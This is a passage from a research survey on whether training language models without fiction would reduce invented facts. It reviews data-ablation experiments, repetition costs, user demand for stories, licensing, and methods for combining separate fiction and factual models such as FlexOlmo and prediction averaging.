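| Narrative (news and blogs) | 44.1% |
| News only | 41.8% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

None of these types is fiction. Lyrics and poems are the closest to creative writing, and the model trained on them did badly on every test, but Myntti and colleagues point out that none of the tests measures how well a model writes verse. Around three quarters of the available narrative text is news. Since the narrative model did better than the news model, the remaining quarter must help. That quarter is largely blogs and may include some short stories, but the experiment can't separate them.

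The models had different strengths on the individual tests. The narrative model did well on questions about social situations and on identifying what pronouns refer to, which fits the results from BERT, but it barely beat random guessing on the harder school science questions. Among the models trained on a single type of text, the one trained on wikis and other informational pages did best on science and academic subjects, but it was mediocre or worse on most of the other tests. A corpus limited to reference works would probably produce a model with strengths and weaknesses like those of the informational model.

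A random sample of everything beat each of the main types on its own, except the hybrid of instructions and information, which did better. Variety therefore has some value in itself, but more variety didn't always help. The best model, which averaged 47.5%, was trained on equal parts instructions, descriptions, the hybrid type and opinion. When Myntti and colleagues added narrative as a fifth part, the average fell to 47.2%, and the score on MMLU, the academic test, fell sharply. Because they kept the total at 100 billion tokens, adding narrative also meant cutting each of the other types from a quarter of the text to a fifth. Wettig and colleagues faced the same kind of trade-off when they found that the best blend for MMLU contained little creative writing.

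News ranked near the bottom here and at the top in Norway, but the results mostly don't conflict, because the models were trained and tested differently. The Norwegian researchers added newspapers to a model that had already learned from a mixed corpus, and much of their score depended on commas, idioms and translation. Myntti and colleagues trained a model only on news, then tested it on science and common sense in English. The same kind of text can do very well or poorly depending on the other training data and the tests, and there is no reason to think fiction is an exception. A single verdict that fiction is good or bad for a model would probably not hold under different tests.

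### Taking the books out

The best-known older experiment removed text instead of adding it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues used the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources that was popular with developers at the time. They grouped the sources into nine categories and trained nine models with 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out a different category each time. They then finetuned each model to answer questions, tested it on 27 sets of questions, and compared it with a model trained on the whole collection.

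Leaving out the books, which were 7% of the data, lowered the average score by 2.7 points. Only leaving out Common Crawl, which was nearly four times as large, lowered it more (4.8 points). Leaving out Wikipedia lowered it by 0.3. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, the model without books lost 3.5 points and the model without Wikipedia lost 1.3. Wikipedia is a much smaller part of the Pile than the books are, and much of its content appears elsewhere on the web, but the result is still evidence against the simple idea that a model learns facts from reference works and only style from books.

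Longpre and colleagues treated books as one category, and the Pile's books included Books3, about a third of which was fiction. The history, science and biography in the rest could account for the whole effect on factual questions, so the experiment doesn't show that novels contributed to it.

The largest loss from removing books was on common sense, 6.5 points, but the other results make it hard to attribute that loss to the missing novels. Common sense scores fell in all nine models. They fell by 5.9 points without biomedical papers, 5.8 without computer code and 3.5 without social media text, which was about 1% of the data. Biomedical papers are unlikely to teach a model much about everyday behavior. More likely, the model trained on everything happened to score well on those particular questions, which would make every removal look harmful.

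Removing books did have one benefit, which was that the model produced less toxic text. The drop was among the largest for any category, because books contain more profanity and sex than most of the Pile. The model also became slightly worse at recognizing toxic text written by others. A developer might reasonably want to exclude some fiction to reduce toxicity, but the proposal's aim is to reduce invented facts.

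### The comparison nobody has run

None of these experiments measured how often a model states invented things as fact. They measured performance on predicting hidden words, multiple-choice questions, short answers to trivia and reading questions, a mix of misconceptions and social bias, and comma use in Norwegian. None asked models open questions and then sorted the false answers by whether they came from a story, and none removed only the fiction from an otherwise ordinary corpus.

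To test whether fiction causes confabulation, a developer could run a simple experiment with three models. The developer would train the first on a normal corpus and the second on the same corpus with the fiction replaced by an equal amount of new nonfiction. For the third, the developer would remove the fiction and repeat some of the remaining nonfiction to fill the gap, which would show whether any improvement came from removing the fiction or from adding new text. All three models would then answer two sets of questions in their own words, with permission to say "I don't know". One set would cover obscure facts that no novelist has touched, such as the birthdays of minor engineers, where little should change if the calibration argument is right. The other would cover subjects on which fiction conflicts with the historical record, such as naval officers of the Napoleonic Wars or battles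 that novelists have moved to a different year. If fiction causes confabulation only by supplying wrong answers, only the answers to the second set should improve. If it also teaches models a general habit of making things up, the answers to both sets should improve.

The test would need to be fairly large. Suppose the ordinary model gets 30% of its answers wrong and fiction causes a tenth of those errors, so the model trained without fiction gets 27% wrong. With 4,326 questions, the size of SimpleQA, the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, so a three-point gap would be detectable. If fiction caused only one error in a hundred, the gap would be 0.3 points, which is too small to detect with that many questions. Results would also vary between training runs, so it would be wise to train each model more than once.

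The cost is not prohibitive. De la Rosa and colleagues used about 50,000 GPU-hours to train a 7-billion-parameter model on their full 82-billion-word corpus, which already had most of its fiction labelled. At two dollars an hour, that is about $100,000 for each model, or about $600,000 to train all three twice.

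## What a factual model would no longer know or be able to do

Removing fiction makes the corpus smaller and removes some true information. A factual model would also know less about fiction and might recognize it less reliably. Users who want stories would have to get them elsewhere. How much this matters depends on the language and on what the developer keeps.

### Replacing the missing text

For an English web corpus, the lost volume hardly matters. Creative writing makes up 1.9% of the text, and a developer can fill the gap by training on a little of the remaining text twice. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how good a substitute this is. They trained models of up to 361 million parameters on English web text, some on fresh text throughout and others on a smaller amount repeated up to 16 times. They define the value of a repeated token as

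(F − U) / (D − U),

where U is the number of different tokens, D is the total including repeats, and F is the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss. For example, if two passes over a billion tokens work as well as 1.9 billion fresh tokens, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one. In the experiments, a second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02. Even at the lower figure, replacing 1.9% of a corpus with repeats does about as much harm as losing 0.25% of it.

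Later passes over the same text help a model less. In models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was half as valuable as a fresh one after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had reported meaningful gains up to about 16 passes. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), the damage grows faster than the number of repeats, so it is better to repeat a lot of text once than a little text many times.

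How many times text can usefully be repeated also depends on the kind of text. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) mixed fresh web pages with specialist text repeated up to seven times. Mathematics worked best at about five passes, and Wikipedia, code and medical text at fewer. English Wikipedia has only a few billion words, so replacing 150 billion tokens of stories with extra copies of it would take more than twenty passes.

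### Why small languages lose more

A developer working in a small language may already be training on all the available text more than once. In Norway's Mímir project, the fiction set made up about 6% of the 82-billion-word corpus, and few languages of Norwegian's size have a national library with nearly every book in digital form.

Chai and Xiong's results give a rough idea of the difference. Compared with the same amount of fresh text, repetition raised the loss by about

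0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1) × N / U.

R is the number of passes, N is the number of parameters and U is again the number of different tokens. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 300 million parameters on 12 billion tokens. In a language with only 3 billion tokens of text, that takes four passes, and the repetition adds 0.0056 to the loss. If the developer removes a tenth of the text as fiction, training takes 4.4 passes and the added loss rises to 0.0073. In a language with 12 billion tokens, removing a tenth raises the added loss from zero to 0.00004, about a fortieth of the increase in the smaller language.

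Even that loss is small, at about the limit of what the experiments could measure. The amount of text available in a language places a tighter limit on how large a model can usefully be. With half a billion tokens of unique text, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes over the text. A larger model or more passes would make predictions worse. With a billion tokens, the best size is 297 million parameters. Removing a tenth of the text would therefore shrink the best model by nearly a tenth.

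Small collections may also tolerate less repetition. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports that, in tests on 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, repeats stayed useful for longer in larger datasets. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that the best number of passes hardly depended on the amount of specialist text, probably because fresh web pages filled the rest of their corpus. A developer could do the same for a small language by mixing its text with fresh text in a larger one. Chai and Xiong worked only with English, so all these estimates for small languages are extrapolations.

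### True information in stories

A novel may describe how a ship's cook keeps the stove lit in a gale, or how a tenant asks for another week to pay the rent. People rarely write these things down elsewhere because everyone involved already knows them. Novelists also explain what their characters want, which a transcript of a real conversation leaves out.

A model can't easily use a single detail from a novel as a fact. Novels mix accurate details with invented ones, and a model that can separate them by checking nonfiction could have learned the accurate ones there. Novels are more useful for patterns that thousands of them share, such as that visitors knock before entering or that people caught lying often get angry. But some shared patterns are wrong. For example, doctors in fiction often use an electric shock to restart a flatlined heart, which doesn't work.

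Nonfiction contains much of the same material as fiction. In Wettig and colleagues' web sample, personal blogs account for 22.9% of tokens (twelve times the share of creative writing), comment sections for 8.3%, and transcripts of speech for 2.5%. Bloggers write at length about their jobs, families and grievances. But nearly all of them write about the present, so a factual model would probably lose more knowledge of daily life in earlier periods than of daily life today.

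If models learned social reasoning mainly from stories, those trained on more stories should do better on Social IQa, a test about people's motives and reactions. Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on different selections of the same web text, and as a side effect the selections differed in their share of creative writing.

| Training text | Creative writing | Social IQa | CommonsenseQA |
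|---|---|---|---|
| Formats blended for MMLU and HellaSwag | 0.3% | 47.4% | 60.1% |
| Formats blended for MMLU | 0.4% | 50.6% | 59.5% |
| Formats blended for HellaSwag | 1.0% | 48.7% | 60.8% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 1.3% | 47.9% | 60.0% |
| Unaltered sample | 1.9% | 49.9% | 59.0% |
| DCLM filter | 5.4% | 50.7% | 63.2% |

The selection with the most creative writing scored highest on both tests, but one with only 0.4% creative writing scored within 0.1 points of it on Social IQa. The unaltered sample, which had the second-largest share, scored lowest on CommonsenseQA, a test of general everyday knowledge. The shares of every other kind of text also varied, so the table offers little support for the idea that stories are essential. The small common-sense gain from novels in Mímir and BERT's better predictions of pronouns and dialogue do not resolve the question either.

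*Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) tried to remove knowledge from a trained model through machine unlearning, which trains a model to undo what it learned from one kind of text. The model scored 46.7% on CommonsenseQA after unlearning books, compared with 57% to 65% after unlearning other material, such as general web pages or computer code. On Social IQa, it scored 43.3% after unlearning books, about the same as after unlearning other material. The books included nonfiction, and unlearning can damage a model in unrelated ways, so this is weak evidence that novels teach common sense and weaker evidence that they teach social reasoning.

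Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, switched off parts of trained models instead. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and selected those that respond more strongly the more a passage resembles a story. They switched off 2,529 such features in Gemma 2 2B and 1,211 in Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the results with switching off the same number of randomly chosen features.

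| Test | Gemma, change in points | Llama, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right ending for a short story | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| Unstated causes and motives in personal blogs | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Elementary science | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| Truth against common misconceptions | +2.8 | +2.5 |
| Preferring replies faithful to a given source | −2.0 | −0.7 |

The drop on the blog questions suggests that models use the same features to understand stories and real people's lives. But a model trained without novels could still develop these features, because they also respond to true stories.

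Liu and colleagues included the last two tests because earlier researchers had found that hallucinated answers are more like stories than accurate ones are. If the features caused confabulation, switching them off should have improved the model's scores on both. Its score on misconceptions rose slightly, its score on faithfulness to a source fell slightly, and its score on a third test of the same kind barely changed. In all three tests the model chose between prepared answers, so they don't measure how often it would invent something in its own words.

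### Did Sherlock Holmes live in Baker Street?

A model needs to know something about fiction to answer well when asked where Sherlock Holmes lived. A good answer includes both that he lived at 221B Baker Street in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories and that no such person ever lived in London.

A model that has read none of the stories but plenty of reviews and encyclopedia entries should manage this easily. It may have an advantage, because an encyclopedia entry opens by calling Holmes a fictional detective, while most of the stories are written as Dr Watson's memoirs and are never identified in the text as fiction. But without the stories, the model would lose details. In "A Scandal in Bohemia", Holmes says that seventeen steps lead up to his rooms. A model that has seen the number once in a review, or not at all, is likely to make one up when asked. Reviews and reference works cover most of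 what people ask about a famous detective, but an obscure novel may have only one review or none. Removing fiction would therefore add confabulations about fiction, even if it reduced others.

If the developer also removed writing about fiction, the cut would be much larger. In Wettig and colleagues' sample, literature, entertainment and games together account for 16% of tokens, including a great deal of text about real authors, actors and musicians.

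Even if a developer removed the reviews along with the stories, Holmes would still appear in travel guides, news reports and directions to the museum in Baker Street. The museum has a plaque, in the style of London's plaques for real residents, that says he lived there from 1881 to 1904. A model whose only information about Holmes came from a tourist's description of the plaque could reasonably answer that he lived there. If the developer somehow removed every mention of him, the model would have to guess from the wording of the question, which suggests a real address. A developer who removes the stories should therefore keep the reviews.

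### Recognizing unfamiliar fiction

Users will still paste stories into a factual model, and search features will still find them. Experiments with toxic text give some idea of how well a model recognizes material that its developer filtered out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The posts made up as much as 25% of the total. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so any change in the models came from the added posts.

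Models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognizing toxic statements. Probes of their internal activity also improved, by about 0.9 percentage points on average between models trained with no 4chan text and those trained with 25%. The extra posts made the models more abusive by default. But when Li and colleagues adjusted the internal activity to suppress toxicity, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on none. They suggest that a model trained on few examples of a concept represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, which makes it harder to detect or suppress without side effects.

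If fiction works the same way, a model trained on novels would be easier to steer away from storytelling when a user wants facts. The comparison is loose, because insults can be recognized from their wording, whereas an invented news report may show no sign that it is false. Training on novels may not help a model much with such reports. A factual model would probably still recognize ordinary novels, because reviews quote passages, encyclopedias explain what a novel is, and some novels would get past any realistic filter. It would be most likely to fail on unfamiliar formats and on text written as if a fictional world were real.

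### How many people want stories

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) looked for fiction in 573,453 English conversations from the first release of WildChat. The Allen Institute for AI collected these between April 2023 and May 2024 by giving free access to ChatGPT models to people who agreed to let it publish their chats. Gupta and colleagues excluded some conversations that were clearly not about fiction, then used a language model to classify whether the user was asking for fiction in the first three exchanges of each of the rest. They defined fiction broadly, including role play, speculative scenarios and erotica. When they checked 300 conversations themselves, they found that 97% of those the model had labelled as fiction were fiction, and that it had identified 94% of the fiction.

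The model detected fiction in 195,271 conversations, or 34%. But 2% of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of those conversations, some by requesting variations on the same story for months. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%. The users weren't typical either. The service required no account and had looser limits than ChatGPT itself, which may have attracted people who wanted explicit material or many stories.

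Other studies also give lower figures. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) used a later and larger release of WildChat and counted individual prompts of at least 20 words. It classified 10.8% of 2.56 million prompts as requests for stories, but a check by hand suggests that about a fifth of those were misclassified, which would bring the share nearer to 8%.

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI researchers Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified messages from a more representative sample of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Fiction was the least common of five kinds of writing request. Writing of all kinds fell from 36% of messages to 24% over the last year of the study, so fiction can't have made up more than about 7% of messages and may have been far less. Games and role play made up another 0.4%. Gupta and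 colleagues distrust such company reports because these don't mention erotica. OpenAI's sample left out deleted conversations and users who gave their age as under 18.

ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even if only 1% asked for fiction, that would be 26 million a day. A company with a general assistant would have to serve those users somehow, whereas one selling a medical reference tool could ignore them. The narrow version of the proposal might affect them more than its small size suggests, because 49% of the fiction conversations in Gupta and colleagues' study involved fan fiction. A model could presumably write some fan fiction from knowledge of the original books and films, but perhaps not in the style that fans expect.

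### What the text costs

Repeating text adds no licence fees, but new text can be expensive. On 19 December 2025 the National Library of Norway agreed to pay 45 million kroner a year, about $4.5 million, to train language models on Norwegian newspapers and similar publications. Kopinor, which licenses work on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers, signed for 23 organizations, and its *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* sets out the terms. The price rises with inflation. The agreement excludes magazines, the specialist press and pictures, and publishers can withdraw their work from future training.

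The agreement cites Mímir as proof that copyrighted text is valuable, and in that project adding newspapers raised the overall score most. The agreement doesn't cover books, so novels would need a separate deal. If the library paid another 45 million kroner a year for the roughly 117,000 books in Mímir's fiction set, it would pay about 385 kroner per book annually. Judged by Mímir's overall score, the novels wouldn't be worth that price, but the score didn't measure most of what novels are likely to be good for.

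Leaving novels out could also reduce a developer's legal risk. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over roughly 480,000 books the company had downloaded from pirate libraries. If a third of the books were fiction, as in Books3, novels accounted for about $500 million of that total. The settlement covered only books with registered US copyrights, which fan fiction almost never has, so blocking the fan fiction archives would not have reduced the payment.

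But the judge in that case had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, and the remaining claim was about the pirated copies. A company that bought 160,000 novels at $15 each would spend $2.4 million. Other courts may be stricter about training itself, and a developer who expects that has a stronger reason to leave novels out. That reason would also apply to the biographies, histories and textbooks that a factual model needs most, because they are under copyright.

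## Training two models and combining them again

A developer could avoid many of these losses by training a separate model on fiction alongside the factual one. Requests that need both models at once would still be difficult to handle.

### Requests that need both kinds of text

Some tasks require recombination, which means inventing some things while keeping others accurate. A historical novelist may want a chapter about the Lisbon earthquake with the right date and hour. A physics teacher may want to explain weightlessness through a story about a falling lift, and a law lecturer may need an imaginary client whose contract raises a real legal question. Emergency planners rehearse hypothetical floods in real cities, with water rising at a realistic rate.

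Suppose a user asks for a short story in which a night nurse gives a patient the correct dose of insulin. For simplicity, say the hospital's chart calls for one unit of fast-acting insulin for every 40 mg/dL by which the patient's blood sugar exceeds 130. (Real doses depend on the patient.) If the story gives the patient a reading of 290, the correct dose is (290 − 130) / 40 = 4 units. Because the reading is invented, nobody could look up the dose before writing that part of the story.

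A router would probably pick the fictional model because of the words "short story". That model may describe the ward at night very well but then have the nurse inject 40 units, a dose that could kill the patient. The factual model is more likely to get the dose right, but its story may read like a training leaflet. A better router wouldn't help, because neither model can both write the story well and get the dose right.

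The fictional model could instead write a draft for the factual model to correct. That might catch the 40 units, but the factual model would have to identify which details are meant to be true. Because it was trained without fiction, it might also replace the invented hospital with a real one.

Routers make mistakes even on requests that clearly belong to one model. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort each test question into math, code, science or other, then sent it to the matching specialist. The math specialist alone averaged 50.4 on two math tests. The routed system scored 41.5 with an OLMo model as the router and 21.5 with a Llama model.

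### Averaging predictions

Both models can also work on the same story. For each token, the system takes a weighted average of their predictions:

p(next token) = w × p_fiction(next token) + (1 − w) × p_fact(next token).

Suppose the next token is the dose. The fictional model gives "40" a probability of 30% and "4" a probability of 5%, while the factual model gives them 1% and 80%. With w at 0.5, the averages are 15.5% for "40" and 42.5% for "4", so the right dose is more likely. With w at 0.95, they are 28.6% and 8.8%, so the dangerous dose is more likely.

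Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, averaged the predictions of specialist models in this way. They set each model's weight according to how well it had predicted the text so far:

weight of model j ∝ prior weight of j × probability that j gave to the text so far.

This is sensible for a text that belongs to one field throughout, but it would work badly for the insulin story. If the fictional model's loss on the story is one bit per token lower than the factual model's, its odds double with every token. After 20 tokens they have grown about a millionfold, so the factual model's prediction has almost no influence when the story reaches the dose. A developer could fix the weights closer to one half, but then the factual model would also influence the dialogue.

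The weight could instead change from token to token. In *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*, Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024) trained a general Llama model to estimate, before each token, whether a second model should generate it. If the estimate passed a threshold, the second model supplied that token and the first continued from there. The system learned when to switch without labels for the switching points, through training to increase the probability of the correct answers in its data.

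One of their second models was Meditron, a medical model, so this experiment is the closest published parallel to the insulin story. On biomedical questions, the general model averaged 33.0 after finetuning, Meditron averaged 33.7, and the pair averaged 35.6. But this Meditron had 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as the general model. With a Meditron the same size as the general model, the pair averaged only 31.4. Even with the large Meditron, the pair scored lower than the general model on questions with short factual answers (21.5 against 23.7). The overall gain came from lists, summaries and yes-or-no questions, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the pair to state a correct dose.

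The results in math were more encouraging. On a set of competition problems, the finetuned general model scored 7.6 and a larger math model scored 6.3, but together they scored 24.5. The math model hadn't been finetuned for the test, which probably lowered its score when it worked alone. Still, the experiment shows that two models together can solve problems that neither solves well alone.

*Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) proposes a similar system, in which an expert fills in only the tokens that the first model is uncertain about. That would help with the insulin dose if the fiction model spread its probability over many numbers. But if the novels in its training data often mention 40 units, it may give 40 a high probability, and the expert wouldn't fill in the dose.

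### Averaging weights

A third method averages the two models' parameters, which are also called weights. The result is a single model of the original size:

θ = w × θ_fiction + (1 − w) × θ_fact,

where θ stands for all the parameters of a model. This usually works only if both models began as copies of the same partly trained model. Two networks trained separately from the start can store similar information in different places, and averaging them destroys it.

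Li and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Averaging the parameters of eight specialists with no shared training raised perplexity into the thousands. When specialists with 1.3 billion parameters had shared half their training, the best weighted average reached 13.4 on the specialists' own fields, compared with 14.2 for a single model trained on everything with the same computing budget. Averaging the specialists' predictions gave 13.0, but that requires running several models.

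A factual model and a fictional model trained entirely apart therefore can't be combined by averaging their weights. The shared training doesn't have to include fiction, though. When Li and colleagues averaged models' predictions, a shared stage that used only Wikipedia worked almost as well as one that used all eight fields, with perplexities of 17.7 and 17.2. Even a shared stage on JavaScript code gave 19.2, slightly better than the 19.8 of a single model trained on everything. A developer could probably train a model on nonfiction first, copy it, and train only the copy on novels.

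Averaging can still fail when the models have had too much separate training. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) averaged models that had specialized in math, code, the use of software tools, and safety. When the math and code models had first trained on a large amount of specialist text, the averaged model scored 6.5 out of 100, compared with 31.3 for the model they all started from. Without that stage, the averaged model scored 36.9. Long training on novels might push a model just as far from the one trained on nonfiction.

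*LoRA Soups* (2024) combines LoRAs, which are small sets of extra parameters that a developer trains while leaving the main model unchanged. Combining a LoRA for math with one for code worked better on problems that needed both skills than training on a mixture of math and code. This supports the idea that separately learned skills can be combined, although both LoRAs relied on a model that had already learned from a broad corpus.

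### FlexOlmo's creative writing expert

The fourth method joins the models inside their layers. Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture of experts has several feedforward parts, called experts, in each layer. A router scores them for every token, runs the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs:

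output = Σ (router's weight for expert i) × (output of expert i).

*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) builds such a model by copying a partly trained model, training the copies on different kinds of text, then putting their feedforward parts side by side and finetuning the combined model. The last step normally requires all the training data in one place. The Allen Institute for AI and its partners designed FlexOlmo to avoid this, so that organizations could contribute experts without sharing private text. One of FlexOlmo's experts specializes in creative writing, though the project was not designed to address confabulation.

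Shi and colleagues used the format classifier from Wettig and colleagues to remove news and creative writing from a web corpus. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of what remained. This "public" model is close to the proposed factual model, although its training data also excluded news and must have included some fiction that the classifier missed.

To make the creative writing expert, they copied the public model's feedforward parts and trained the copies on 50 billion tokens from a set of 202 billion. They kept the original parts running alongside, unchanged, so that the expert would learn to work with them. They made experts for news, academic papers, educational text, math, code and Reddit the same way. They also trained ordinary copies of the public model on each set, to see how well a specialist performs alone.

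| Model | MMLU | Trivia and reading | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 55.9 | 58.8 | 47.8 |
| Specialist in creative writing | 31.5 | 43.9 | 67.5 |
| Specialist in news | 36.4 | 48.6 | 26.9 |
| Specialist in academic papers | 33.8 | 45.2 | 23.0 |
| Averaged predictions of the best two models per question | 59.4 | 57.7 | 54.4 |
| FlexOlmo with all eight experts | 60.4 | 59.8 | 62.2 |

The specialist in creative writing lost 24 points on MMLU and ended up not far above the 25% that guessing would give, but the specialist in academic papers lost nearly as much, 22 points. As in the Norwegian experiment, the harm seems to come from long training on one kind of text, whether or not the text is true.

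The combined model kept almost three quarters of the gain on poems and scored higher than the public model on both factual measures, so it avoided most of the creative specialist's losses. Its factual gains probably came from other experts, such as those for educational text and math.

Shi and colleagues didn't report what happens when only the creative writing expert is added or removed. They did remove the news expert, which made the model worse at writing news but changed its other scores little. For fiction, the nearest comparison is an earlier version of FlexOlmo that had only the public, math, code and educational experts. It scored 59.9 on MMLU and 59.8 on trivia and reading, nearly identical to the full version's scores. The full version added creative writing together with news, academic papers and Reddit, so a gain from one of those could hide a small harm from fiction. The tests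 of the earlier version were also shorter. Even so, there is no sign that a separate fiction expert makes the model less factual.

The creative score comes from a narrow test. Each model had to continue a poem from its first four lines, and another language model graded the continuations for craft, coherence and clarity. Most of the poems in the collection were from the Renaissance. A model could do well without being able to plot a story, and nobody checked the continuations for factual errors. None of FlexOlmo's tests measured recombination.

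In principle, FlexOlmo suits the insulin story better than a router that picks one model. It uses four of its eight experts for each token and can choose a different four in each layer, so the creative and academic experts could both help generate the dose. But the router's scores start from the average content of each expert's training documents, so they reflect what kind of text a token resembles rather than whether it has to be true. The router may therefore treat a number in a story like the rest of the story.

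FlexOlmo also lets an operator switch experts off. A company could switch off the creative expert when using the model as a medical reference tool and keep it on when using the model as a general assistant. That seems better than deleting fiction before training, because nobody yet knows how much harm the fiction does.

### Successors from 2026

Most recent work has divided training data into categories other than fiction and nonfiction. Morrison and colleagues extended FlexOlmo's approach to post-training, with separate experts for math, code, software tools and safety. Their combined model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for a single model that repeated the later stages of training on all the data. Training the experts separately made the model slightly worse, but one expert could be replaced without retraining the others.

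They also found that a specialist needs general text. The math specialist scored 25.8 overall after finetuning on math examples alone, and 36.8 with general examples mixed in. If the same is true of novels, a good fiction model would need a fair amount of nonfiction, so the separation would be less clean than proposed.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) reject fixed categories in *EMO* because such categories are often ambiguous and limit what a model can learn. Their model has 128 experts per layer and runs eight for each token. During training, the router selects a pool of experts for each document, and every token in that document must use experts from the pool. Because a document usually stays on one subject, groups of experts come to specialize in subjects such as math or health without any labels.

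With only the most relevant quarter of its experts, EMO lost about one percentage point on MMLU, while an ordinary mixture of experts lost about ten. With a design like this, developers don't have to decide whether a historical novel counts as fiction. For the insulin story, the pool could include experts that have learned from both novels and medical text. But a developer couldn't remove fiction by switching off one expert, because more than one would have learned from it.

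### What two models cost

Training a model takes roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

arithmetic operations. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the model.

In the earlier example, the corpus has 10 trillion tokens, 4% of them fiction. If each model has 7 billion parameters, a mixed model would need 6 × 7 billion × 10 trillion, or 4.2 × 10²³, operations. A factual model trained on the 9.6 trillion tokens of nonfiction would need 4.03 × 10²³, and a fictional model trained on the other 0.4 trillion would need 0.17 × 10²³. Splitting the corpus therefore leaves the total training computation unchanged.

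The fictional model would be much weaker, though, because it would have to learn grammar, spelling and how the everyday world works from 4% of the text. The factual model would learn most of the same things separately. Repeating the fiction 24 times would give the fictional model 9.6 trillion tokens, but it would nearly double the total cost, and the later repeats would add little.

Shared training is a better solution. A developer could train one model on 5 trillion tokens of nonfiction and copy it. One copy would then train on the remaining 4.6 trillion tokens of nonfiction, and the other would train on the 0.4 trillion tokens of fiction. The total is still 10 trillion tokens, but the fiction model now learns from 5.4 trillion.

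Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, studied when to make the copies. If K models share the first D tokens and then train on D′ tokens each, the total is

D + K × D′.

The researchers automatically sorted web text into 16 groups by meaning. For models with 1.3 billion parameters and a total budget of 720 billion tokens, they estimated that it was best to train one shared model on the first 340 billion tokens before splitting it into specialists, which left about 24 billion tokens for each specialist. Together, the specialists did 1.5% to 2% better on general tests than one model trained on everything throughout. In a related test with models of this size, splitting from the start did much worse.

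One possible reason for the gain is that a small model has limited room for facts. Seto and colleagues had very small models memorize two phone books of 80,000 invented entries each. When the books had no entries in common and the training budget was tight, the models recalled the most if they trained together for only 20% to 40% of the time. With much longer joint training, a single model couldn't hold both books, and its accuracy collapsed. Similarly, a factual model might remember more if it didn't have to store the plots of novels. But fiction is a small part of most corpora and shares much of its content with other text, so the saving would probably be small. Seto and colleagues' system also picks one model from the opening of a text and uses it to the end, so it wouldn't solve the problem with the insulin story.

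Most methods make the finished system more expensive to run. FlexOlmo has 7 billion parameters with one expert and 37 billion with eight, so each additional expert adds about 4.3 billion. The estimates below, for a nonfiction model and a fiction model, assume two bytes per parameter.

| Method | Memory | Work per token, relative to one model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one model | 28 GB | 1 |
| Average predictions | 28 GB | 2 |
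| Average weights | 14 GB | 1 |
| Join as experts and run both | 23 GB | About 1.6 |

A company with millions of users may care more about the last column than about the cost of training. Training a fiction expert on top of an existing factual model can be cheap. FlexOlmo's public model took three days to train on 512 chips. That is about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000 at two dollars per GPU-hour. The creative writing expert trained on a twentieth as many tokens, so the formula gives about $3,700. The real cost would be somewhat higher because the original expert ran alongside it.

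### Using invented people to reduce confabulation

These methods all divide training by type of text. In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead use invented text to separate knowledge from skill within one model. They designed Prereq-Tune to keep a model from learning to guess when it is finetuned on unfamiliar facts.

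The method teaches the facts first, so that the model doesn't have to guess while it learns to write. For biographies, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes biographies of invented people, using real ones from Wikipedia as examples. The researchers discard any whose names match a Wikipedia entry and split the rest into single statements.
2. They select several different sets of statements about each person and train a separate "knowledge" LoRA on each set, with every statement paraphrased in several ways.
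3. They freeze the knowledge LoRAs and train one "skill" LoRA to write biographies. Each biography contains only the facts in the knowledge LoRA that is in place at the time. If that LoRA has only an invented person's birth year, the correct biography gives the year and leaves out the birthplace.
4. They remove the knowledge LoRAs and use the skill LoRA with the original model to write about real people.

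The third step rewards the model for writing only what it has already learned. Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B and compared it with ordinary finetuning on real and invented text.

| Finetuning | Correct claims in biographies | Claims per biography | Correct claims on medical topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text, ordinary method | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% |
| Invented text, ordinary method | 15.4% | 20.6 | 64.4% |
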